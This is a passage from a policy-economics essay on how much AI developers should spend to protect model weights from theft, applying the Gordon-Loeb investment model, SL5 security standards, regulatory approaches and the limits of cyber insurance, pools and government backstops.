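Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra spending always lowers the risk, with diminishing returns, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the company likes. They also assumed that the company already has some security, so it pays no fixed cost before the first improvement. They studied two families of formulas for the remaining risk, *v*/(1 + *az*)^*b*, with *b* at least 1, and *v*^(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. For every formula in these families, the best budget is below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra spending.

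For the imaginary developer, take the simplest formula, *v*/(1 + *az*), with *v* = 5% a year and *a* = 1 per $10m. The first $10m of extra spending then halves the risk, $20m cuts it to a third and $40m to a fifth. The best budget is

*z* = (√(*a* × *v* × *L*) − 1) / *a* = (√25 − 1) × $10m = $40m

At that point the annual risk is 1% and the expected loss is $50m. Adding the $40m budget gives a total of $90m a year, compared with $250m for doing nothing. The budget is 16% of the original expected loss. With this formula, that share peaks at 25%, when *a* × *v* × *L* equals 4.

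Because of the square root, an error in the estimated theft rate changes the best budget proportionally less than it changes the expected loss. If the true rate is 0.23 thefts a year, the expected loss is 4.6 times as large, but the best budget is only 2.4 times as large, at $97m.

### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit only for their two families of formulas and left open whether it held more widely. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing a formula that meets all their assumptions and calls for a budget of nearly 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical assumption about the smoothness of the curve raises the figure to nearly 100%.

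A simpler case shows why. Suppose every dollar buys the same reduction in risk, and $240m removes the risk completely. A company with an expected loss of $250m gains slightly more than a dollar from each dollar it spends, so it should spend the full $240m. Some security projects may work roughly like this, such as protecting a fixed number of similar servers when a thief could use any one of them.

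The model also assumes that the company's spending doesn't affect how often attackers try. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the best defence budget can be as large as the whole potential loss. The original model's budget is too low over a wide range of starting conditions. The best budget can also jump abruptly between nothing and the maximum. Such a jump fits states that steal weights only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, because spending slightly too little to deter them may achieve little.

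In other cases, the best budget is zero even though the danger is great. Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, spending that lowers a 50% chance of success to 25% would lower a 90% chance only to 81%. A developer that expected top-priority operations to succeed 90% of the time might therefore spend nothing on stopping them and concentrate on criminals and standard state operations. That could be rational for the developer, but it would leave the most capable thieves unopposed.

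The model also leaves out time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets attacks arrive in bursts and protection go out of date. In its simulations, a company does better by raising spending when attacks become more frequent than by following a fixed plan. This suits an organisation under constant attack, such as a developer fending off criminals. It is less useful against a state operation that comes once in 25 years and may go unnoticed. But protection goes out of date whoever the attacker is. The $40m in the example is a yearly cost only if the protection wears out within a year. If it lasts longer, the developer can afford more of it.

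### What the public would want the developer to spend

The same formula can include harm to people other than the developer. If one theft costs the developer and everyone else a total of $100bn, the best budget rises from $40m to about $214m a year.

The developer has little reason to spend the extra $174m. It would cut the developer's own expected loss from $50m to $11m a year, leaving the company $135m worse off. For everyone together, the expected loss would fall from $1bn to $224m a year, a saving of more than four times the cost. The gap can be wider still when security is expensive:

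| Extra spending that halves the risk | Best budget for the developer ($5bn per theft) | Best budget for everyone ($100bn per theft) |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $15m | $70m |
| $10m | $40m | $214m |
| $100m | $58m | $607m |
| $1bn | $0 | $1.2bn |

Nobody has measured which row applies to model weights. In the last row, a developer that counts only its own losses should buy no extra security, while the public would want it to spend over a billion dollars a year.

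Gordon and Loeb would probably object to the right-hand column, because they assumed a company that cares only about average results and said the model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. A government that especially wanted to avoid a catastrophe would spend more than the table suggests. The $100bn figure is a guess about a heavy-tailed loss, so it could be far too low or too high. But even if the loss were $20bn, the budget that is best for everyone would be $90m, more than twice what the developer would choose.

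### Security that comes in large steps

The formula assumes that a developer can buy protection in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb defended this as an approximation because a company can usually spread out its spending, and can later dismiss staff or sell equipment. However, the highest levels of protection for weights cannot be bought in small amounts.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of what SL5 might require, from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading developers. The network where a company develops and trains its models would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in a still more isolated part of that network, inside one building, behind hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. The buildings would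 follow American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals. The AI chips would need protections that current commercial chips lack and that chipmakers take years to add.

Half of these measures would provide less than half the protection, because a network with even one forgotten outside connection is not isolated. A shielded building is also hard to resell except to another company with secrets to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years, so a developer could not get this protection quickly once a dangerous model appears.

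Suppose the imaginary developer can either do nothing or buy a security package that costs $300m a year and cuts the risk from every attacker by 80%. At 0.05 thefts a year, the package reduces expected annual losses by $200m, so the developer should not buy it. At 0.23 thefts a year, the reduction is $920m, so the developer should buy it. The package breaks even at 0.075 thefts a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the theft rate reaches that level if top-priority operations occur once every 11 years instead of the assumed once every 25, and their true frequency is almost unknown.

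### Paying in research time

Slower development may be a bigger burden than the money spent on security. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, SL5 would be a heavy burden mostly for this reason. One cause of the slowdown, according to the draft standard, is that developers may train a single model across several distant data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data. If staff had to carry that data on drives, such training might be impossible or have to work very differently. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as one speculative option, that the sites could exchange updates once a day.

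Anthropic has already given up development time for security. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety.

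In the earlier example, a model's six-month lead was worth $1.8bn. If the developer releases that model six weeks late while its rivals keep going, the lead shrinks to four and a half months, the starting premium falls from $600m to $450m a month, and the lead's total value falls to about $1.0bn. The delay therefore costs roughly $0.8bn, or 20 times the $40m budget from the Gordon-Loeb formula. Part of that would be the price of better alignment, but a developer that compared security measures only on direct spending would still miss most of the cost.

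The loss would be much smaller if rivals slowed down too, because the developer would keep its lead. AI Lab Watch therefore argues that strong security requires coordination. It adds that coordination is hard because companies cannot easily prove how secure they are, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners.

People also disagree about whether slower research harms the public, so two governments could agree on every number in the theft estimate and still want very different levels of security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. Someone who accepts this would see the delay caused by strict security as a benefit, at least if China slowed down as well, while someone who mainly fears falling behind China would see it as a serious harm.

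### Requirements based on what a model can do

A company or government can also set security requirements without estimating how often theft occurs. It assesses what a thief could do with a model, then requires a matching level of protection. Such rules are common in written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that protecting weights is a shared element.

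The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry for two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. For novel weapons, it plans to maintain at least its existing protections and cover more kinds of misuse. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of critical development work.

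In earlier, stricter versions of the policy, Anthropic said it would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. That is a reasonable worry about safety as well as profit, but it means competitive pressure can weaken the requirements a company sets for itself as well as shrink its security budget.

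The wording of a requirement can also leave unclear how much protection it requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier Anthropic policy 10% on setting measurable containment thresholds. The policy committed Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" but didn't specify what share of attempts could succeed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a more specific rule. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based the draft mainly on the European Union's code of practice and partly on California's law. For example, a developer would need SL3 protection before it developed a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours.

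The official texts leave more to the developer. Companies that sign the European code agree to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, based on what their models can do. The code exempts models less capable than one anybody can download, which makes sense because stealing such a model would add little harm. California's law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but does not set a minimum level of security. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that American law should require a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", with regular tests in which hired attackers try to get in. Developers would have to tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the tests found and whether they had fixed them.

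Requirements also need someone to check and enforce them. For RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and payment cards. Regimes worked less well when the overseeing body, the requirements, the inspections or the penalties were weak. The researchers compared four options for AI:

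| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards in law, enforced by a government agency | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for government use | Developers that want federal contracts | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

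Only the first option would affect a developer that preferred to save the money. Mitch and colleagues warn that this option could also keep small companies out of the market and help foreign rivals that face no such rules. They conclude that the choice should depend mostly on how dangerous policymakers think AI is and whether they trust market incentives to deal with the danger.

A fixed requirement therefore still depends on an estimate, though a much rougher one. If a government forces developers to buy the $300m package and believes the annual risk of theft is 5%, it is implicitly valuing the harm from one theft at $7.5bn or more. If it believes the harm is $100bn, the package is worth buying whenever the annual risk exceeds about 0.4%. Adding $0.8bn a year for slower research raises that threshold to about 1.4%. Both the 5% and the 21% estimates are well above it, so the government could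 set the rule without knowing which is right. The developer has only $5bn at stake, so it would need to know which is right before deciding whether to buy the package.

### Decisions that do not need the number

A developer can make some choices in the same way. Suppose that requiring a second person to approve access to the weights costs $1m a year and halves an insider's chance of success. If a theft costs $5bn, the rule pays for itself as long as insiders would otherwise steal the weights more than once every 2,500 years. The estimated rate is one insider theft every 200 years, so the rule would be worth having even if that estimate were more than ten times too high.

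For larger budgets, the developer can look for a robust choice, meaning one that does fairly well under every plausible estimate rather than best under a single one. With the smooth formula, a budget of $40m is ideal at 0.05 thefts a year but costs the developer $66m a year more than the ideal budget if the true rate is 0.23. A budget of $97m is ideal at 0.23 and costs $31m a year more than the ideal budget if the true rate is 0.05. A budget of about $69m is within $11m of the best possible result in both cases, so the developer could choose it without knowing how often states try to steal the weights.

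The same reasoning gives the value of better information. If the developer considers the two rates equally likely, its best budget is $74m, and spending and theft together cost it an average of $157m a year. If it could learn the true rate before choosing, the average would fall to $147m, so perfect knowledge of the most uncertain input would be worth only $10m a year. With the all-or-nothing $300m package, it would be worth $50m, because a wrong decision costs more when the developer cannot choose a budget in between.

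Some information is much cheaper than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that a basic outside audit of safety and security costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one with continuous access and specialised technical checks costs several million dollars a year. Auditors can examine how easily an attacker would succeed, though they cannot count a foreign state's plans. If the developer thinks a standard state operation is equally likely to have a 2% or a 22% chance of success, finding out which is right would be worth about $11m a year under the smooth formula. An audit would only partly settle the question, so a basic audit is easier to justify than the most expensive one.

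A developer can also pay for preparation that lets it postpone the decision. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. They would start early on the buildings and chips that take years, and leave the measures that disrupt research until later. Suppose this preparation costs $200m and cuts the wait for full protection from two years to six months. If SL5 turns out to be needed, and the annual risk of theft is 5% until it is in place, the preparation avoids an expected $7.5bn of public harm at $100bn per theft. It is therefore worth the cost to the public if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 3%. For the developer, which loses $5bn per theft, the chance would have to be above 53%.

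## Whether the risk can be insured

Insurance would let a developer exchange a small chance of a very large loss for a fixed yearly payment. But a large developer can probably insure only a small fraction of the loss from weight theft, and many policies exclude some or all thefts by states, which are the most capable thieves.

### How an underwriter would price the cover

An underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts and on what terms, starts by calculating the expected payout. The imaginary developer has a 5% annual chance of a theft that would cost it $5bn. Hardly any insurer would cover a loss that large in full, so the policy has a limit, which is the most it will pay. With a $300m limit, the expected payout is 5% × $300m, or $15m a year. If a theft happens, the policy covers 6% of the loss and the developer bears the other $4.7bn.

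The premium must exceed the expected payout. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) list two additions in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*: a loading for bad luck and errors in the estimate, and the insurer's expenses. Much of the loading pays for capital. An insurer that might owe $300m next year has to keep money available, and its shareholders want a return for putting that money at risk. The table assumes $270m of capital, an extra return of 8% a year and $4m of expenses.

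| Part of the premium | Insurer is confident of a 5% risk | Insurer thinks 5% and 21% equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | $15m | $39m |
| Return on capital | $22m | $22m |
| Expenses | $4m | $4m |
| Premium | $41m | $65m |

An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies could charge less for capital, because the same money can back all of them if they rarely pay out at the same time.

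Underwriters also use deductibles and exclusions to reduce payouts. A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays before the cover starts. It works well against small claims but would not reduce the payout here, since a $5bn loss would exhaust the limit even after a $100m deductible. Excluding thefts by states would reduce the expected payout to $3m, because states account for 0.04 of the developer's 0.05 expected thefts a year.

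For a large developer, the policy may not be worth $41m. At Anthropic's late-2026 revenue, $300m is less than two days of sales. The company could absorb a loss of that size, and the policy would not cover the larger losses that could seriously harm it. The same cover could save a small developer from bankruptcy.

### The conditions of insurability

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging whether insurers can cover a risk. Biener and colleagues applied them to cyber risk, using 994 losses reported between 1971 and 2009. The last column of the table below applies the criteria to weight theft.

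| Criterion | Cyber risk in 2015 | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Random, independent losses | Problematic | Not met: few developers, who share the same attackers |
| Manageable maximum loss | Not problematic | Met for a single policy, because of its limit |
| Moderate average loss | Not problematic | Not met: possibly billions of dollars |
| Enough loss events | Not problematic | Not met: none confirmed |
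| Limited information asymmetry | Problematic | Not met: developers keep their defences secret |
| Affordable premium | Becoming less problematic | Doubtful: the loading can exceed the expected payout |
| Acceptable cover limits | Problematic | Not met for large developers |
| Consistent with public policy | Less problematic | Mostly met |
| Legal to insure | Less problematic | Partly met: many countries ban insurance against fines |

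Independence matters because it makes an insurer's total payouts predictable. With 1,000 independent policies like the one above, the standard deviation of yearly payouts would be about 14% of their average. With five independent policies, it would be almost twice the average. If one state campaign stole the weights of all five developers at once, it would be more than four times the average. Ordinary cyber losses are more independent. Biener and colleagues found that only 16.8% of the incidents they studied were related to a loss at another firm.

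The theft rate is also very hard to estimate. Twenty developer-years without a known theft were compatible with rates from 0.01% to 9.6% a year, so the expected annual payout on a $300m policy could be anywhere from $30,000 to $29m. Insurers have accepted poorly understood risks before. They began covering commercial satellites in 1965, when few had flown, and charged accordingly. Weight theft is harder to insure because a theft may go undetected, whereas a failed launch is soon known, and because attackers change their tactics when security improves.

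A limit caps what the insurer pays on the developer's own policy, but the insurer may also cover the hospitals and banks that criminals attack with the stolen model. Those claims would fall under other policies, so one theft could cost the insurer far more than $300m.

An insurer also needs proof that a loss has happened, a condition Berliner did not list separately. Cyber policies often cover incidents that the customer discovers while the policy is in force, so a theft that nobody notices produces no claim. If developers notice 60% of thefts, the expected payout falls from $15m to $9m. When a developer discovers a theft years later, it and the insurer may disagree about which year's policy applies and what the developer knew when it bought the cover. A theft is easiest to prove when the thief publishes the weights, because the developer can compare the published files with its own.

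Moral hazard, the tendency of insured customers to take less care, is a limited problem here because a developer that still bears 94% of the loss has almost as much reason to protect its weights as before. Adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, is more serious. Suppose the insurer cannot tell a developer with a 5% risk from one with a 21% risk, so it charges both $65m. The safer developer may find this too expensive and go without. If only the riskier one buys, the insurer has to raise the premium to $89m to cover its costs.

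### What cyber policies leave out

A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, income lost while systems are down, and some claims by outsiders. Biener and colleagues found that policies often do not cover trade-secret losses and usually exclude espionage. Insurers have good reason to avoid covering trade secrets, since it is hard to agree on what a stolen one was worth.

Even a policy with no limit would leave gaps. In the $5bn example, about $2bn of the loss, or 40%, is a European fine, which is uninsurable where the law bans insurance against fines. Sales lost to a stolen copy would probably not be covered either, because they would count as loss of a trade secret. Ten days offline would cost about $1.8bn, but the developer could claim for this only if the policy covers a voluntary shutdown to search for an intruder. Some policies also cover extortion payments, but these are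 poor value here because the criminals can still keep a copy.

Cyber policies may also exclude theft by a state. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many specialist insurers sell cover, required its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023. Lloyd's feared a single attack that would disable thousands of customers at once. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sets out the kinds of clause that Lloyd's still permits. The broadest excludes every state-backed attack. Others exclude attacks that form part of a war, and peacetime attacks that significantly impair a state. Turk accepts that not all state-backed attacks endanger the whole market. The theft of one developer's weights probably would not, but it can still fall under the exclusions.

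The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) excludes losses from a "cyber operation", which includes a state's use of a computer to copy or remove information. That definition fits weight theft by a state almost exactly, and it also seems to cover an employee who copied the weights on a foreign government's orders. If a state's agents carried the drives out of the building, the developer could argue that nobody had used a computer system.

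A narrower model clause from the same month, the association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, applies in peacetime only if the operation does major harm to a state's essential services or to its "security or defence". American officials and a developer's lawyers might disagree about whether the theft of a model does such harm. The exclusion also does not apply to effects on computers outside the harmed state. If a court decided that a theft had done major harm to American security, a developer might still recover its loss if the thieves had taken the weights from a data centre in Norway, but not if they had taken them from one in Texas. On its page of *cyber war clauses*, the association declines to advise whether any of them would work in a particular case.

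Insurers also have to show that a state was responsible. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022), a law firm's analysis of earlier versions of the clauses, quotes American intelligence officials who called attribution "painstaking" and "difficult". If insurers could attribute only half of the state thefts in the example to a state, the expected payout under the broadest clause would be $9m, compared with $3m if they could attribute them all. The developer usually knows most about the break-in, but such a policy gives it a reason not to investigate thoroughly, because it would lose its claim if investigators named a government.

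The best-known insurance dispute over a state cyberattack concerned NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4bn, according to Carrier Management (2023). Merck had $1.75bn of property cover above a $150m deductible. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". Their consultants concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled for Merck in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) because the exclusion required military action. The trial court never had to decide who had launched the attack. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024.

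A developer could not rely on Merck's victory. The trial judge had criticised the insurers for leaving old wording unchanged as cyberattacks became common, but newer clauses name cyber operations explicitly. Even with Merck's policies, a developer might have lost regardless of the war exclusion, because those policies covered the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data, and copying weights does none of these things.

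Since 2025 insurers have also sought to exclude harm done by AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for permission to limit their liability for AI agents and chatbots (gwintrob, *Insurance Companies Seek to Limit AI Liability Coverage*). By November 2026 such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Many other policies do not mention AI, and a think tank has warned that this could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). For a developer, these terms matter mostly after the theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, the developer's insurer might refuse the claim because an AI system did the damage.

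### What cover AI developers have

The most specific public figure for an AI developer's insurance cover is over a year old and disputed. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in October that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of the broker Aon. One person told the Financial Times that the amount was significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible cost of the lawsuits against OpenAI. Aon's head of cyber risk said insurers broadly lacked enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

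OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the customer it insures. A captive can make saving more disciplined and may be able to buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Without reinsurance, the developer still pays for its own losses. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that Anthropic was also considering using investors' money.

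Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public disclosed that insurance against lawsuits over its managers' decisions was costing more, and that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without any upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5bn copyright settlement. Anthropic warned investors that a severe AI incident might exceed the capacity or expertise of the whole insurance industry, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning agrees with what Aon said a year earlier.

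None of these figures is specifically for weight theft. The $300m was for AI risks in general, so a claim for stolen weights might have to be paid from the same money as copyright and injury claims. According to EconoFact, insurers doubt they can cover large AI losses partly because they lack reliable incident data, and there is less data on weight theft than on almost any other kind of AI loss.

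### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Even perfectly priced insurance gives a developer no more financial incentive to prevent theft than it would have without cover. Supporters of AI insurance hope that insurers will raise standards across the industry by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more, but the higher charges at best restore the incentive that the cover removes. In the earlier example, a $40m security budget cuts the annual risk of theft from 5% to 1%, which saves an uninsured developer $200m a year in expected losses. A developer with $300m of cover at a fixed premium saves only $188m, because the other $12m is a fall in the insurer's expected payout. If the insurer cuts the premium by that $12m, the developer again saves the full $200m.

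Insurers can improve security in other ways, such as by knowing which measures work or refusing cover to companies that lack them. Economic models give conflicting results on the overall effect. In one model reviewed by Biener and colleagues, companies invest less in security than is best for society when their risks are correlated and insurers cannot easily verify losses. In two other studies they review, insurance raises security spending, partly because specialist insurers spread good practice. Weight theft closely fits the first model's assumptions.

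Ordinary cyber insurance has a mixed record of improving companies' security. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, concluded in 2021 that it had done less than policymakers had hoped. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to require multifactor authentication and reliable backups. That was an improvement, but it came after thousands of claims had shown insurers what criminals were exploiting. Insurers have no such claims for model weights, and the leading developers already use stronger login checks than most insurers would think to require. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would not show whether insurance improves security, because companies that buy it may have been more careful to begin with.

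Competition also limits what insurers can demand. The 2022 Lloyd's rule was controversial because some members thought it put them at a disadvantage against insurers elsewhere, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). An insurer that required SL4 protection in return for $300m of cover would have even less leverage, because a developer could buy from another insurer or go without cover, and either would cost less than rebuilding its data centres.

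Insurers could more plausibly help by paying for outside inspections. A basic audit would cost $600,000, about 1.5% of a $41m premium, and would let an insurer distinguish a developer with a 5% risk of theft from one with a 21% risk. Biener and colleagues consider such assessments a central benefit of cyber insurance for customers. But the inspectors would have to see defences that developers hide even from most of their own staff, and a written description of those defences would be worth stealing.

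### Pools, mandates and public backstops

Private insurance does little about harm to the public because developers rarely have to pay for it. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be liable, up to a cap, for catastrophic harm from their models even if they had not been negligent, and the law would require them to insure against it.

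The American nuclear insurance scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large plant buys $500m of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166m for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16bn. If that isn't enough, Congress decides what to do. After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurers paid about $71m. The insurers also inspect plants, and each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety because it would help pay for their accidents.

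With five developers, a fund of the same size would need about $3.2bn from each and would cover only 16% of a $100bn harm. Shared liability might encourage the companies to check one another's defences. However, AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and could share safety lessons without helping a rival. A reactor accident also happens at a known place, but if criminals used AI to attack a bank, investigators might never learn whether the model was stolen or one that anybody can download, so the bank could not prove which fund owed it money.

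After September 11, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act so that businesses could buy cover again. The Act requires insurers to offer it. Once insured losses across the industry pass $200m, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The deductible is 20% of the insurer's premiums from the previous year in the types of insurance that the Act covers. An insurer with $1bn of such premiums would pay the first $200m of a $300m claim and $20m of the rest, and the government would pay $80m.

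Weight theft would not qualify for the federal terrorism insurance backstop. The Treasury secretary has to certify that an attack was violent or dangerous and was an attempt to coerce the public or the government, and a spy who quietly copies a file is not trying to coerce anyone. Congress could write a broader law, but a backstop only shares losses that insurers have agreed to cover, so it would not pay for the value of stolen secrets unless policies began to cover it.

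Making cover compulsory would solve the adverse selection problem, because safer developers could not drop out. It would also force developers to deal with inspectors. But if the law required more cover than insurers were willing to sell, insurers would in effect decide who could train frontier models. Requiring only the amount they sell today would have little effect on the largest companies. Biener and colleagues mention compulsory cover and a government insurer of last resort as options for cyber risk generally, and warn that either could have harmful side effects.

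Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money in a trust and receive interest, but some or all of the money goes to the insurer if a specified event happens. The first cyber catastrophe bond, in January 2023, raised $45m, and four more raised a total of $415m later that year. A bond for weight theft would need a payout trigger that everyone could verify. Publication of the exact weights would work well, but the bond would then never pay out for a theft that a state kept secret. Investors who also own technology shares might want a high return, since news of a major theft could lower the value of both the bond and their shares.

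A government may know which states are trying to steal weights and can use intelligence to work out who succeeded, which gives it an advantage over every private insurer. It could agree to pay for the part of any public harm between $10bn and $100bn and charge the developer a fee. If a theft would cause $100bn of harm and the annual risk is 5%, the fair fee is 5% × $90bn, or $4.5bn a year. Charging nothing would be a subsidy of that size, and could leave developers with less reason to worry about harm to the public than they have now.

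A fee could create a far stronger incentive to protect the weights than any private policy does. Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% would lower the fee by $3.6bn a year, 18 times the $200m the developer saves on its own losses. The fee would still depend on a very uncertain theft rate and an equally uncertain $100bn. But the government could base discounts on tests in which hired attackers try to reach the weights, which would reward better security even if nobody knew the true rate.
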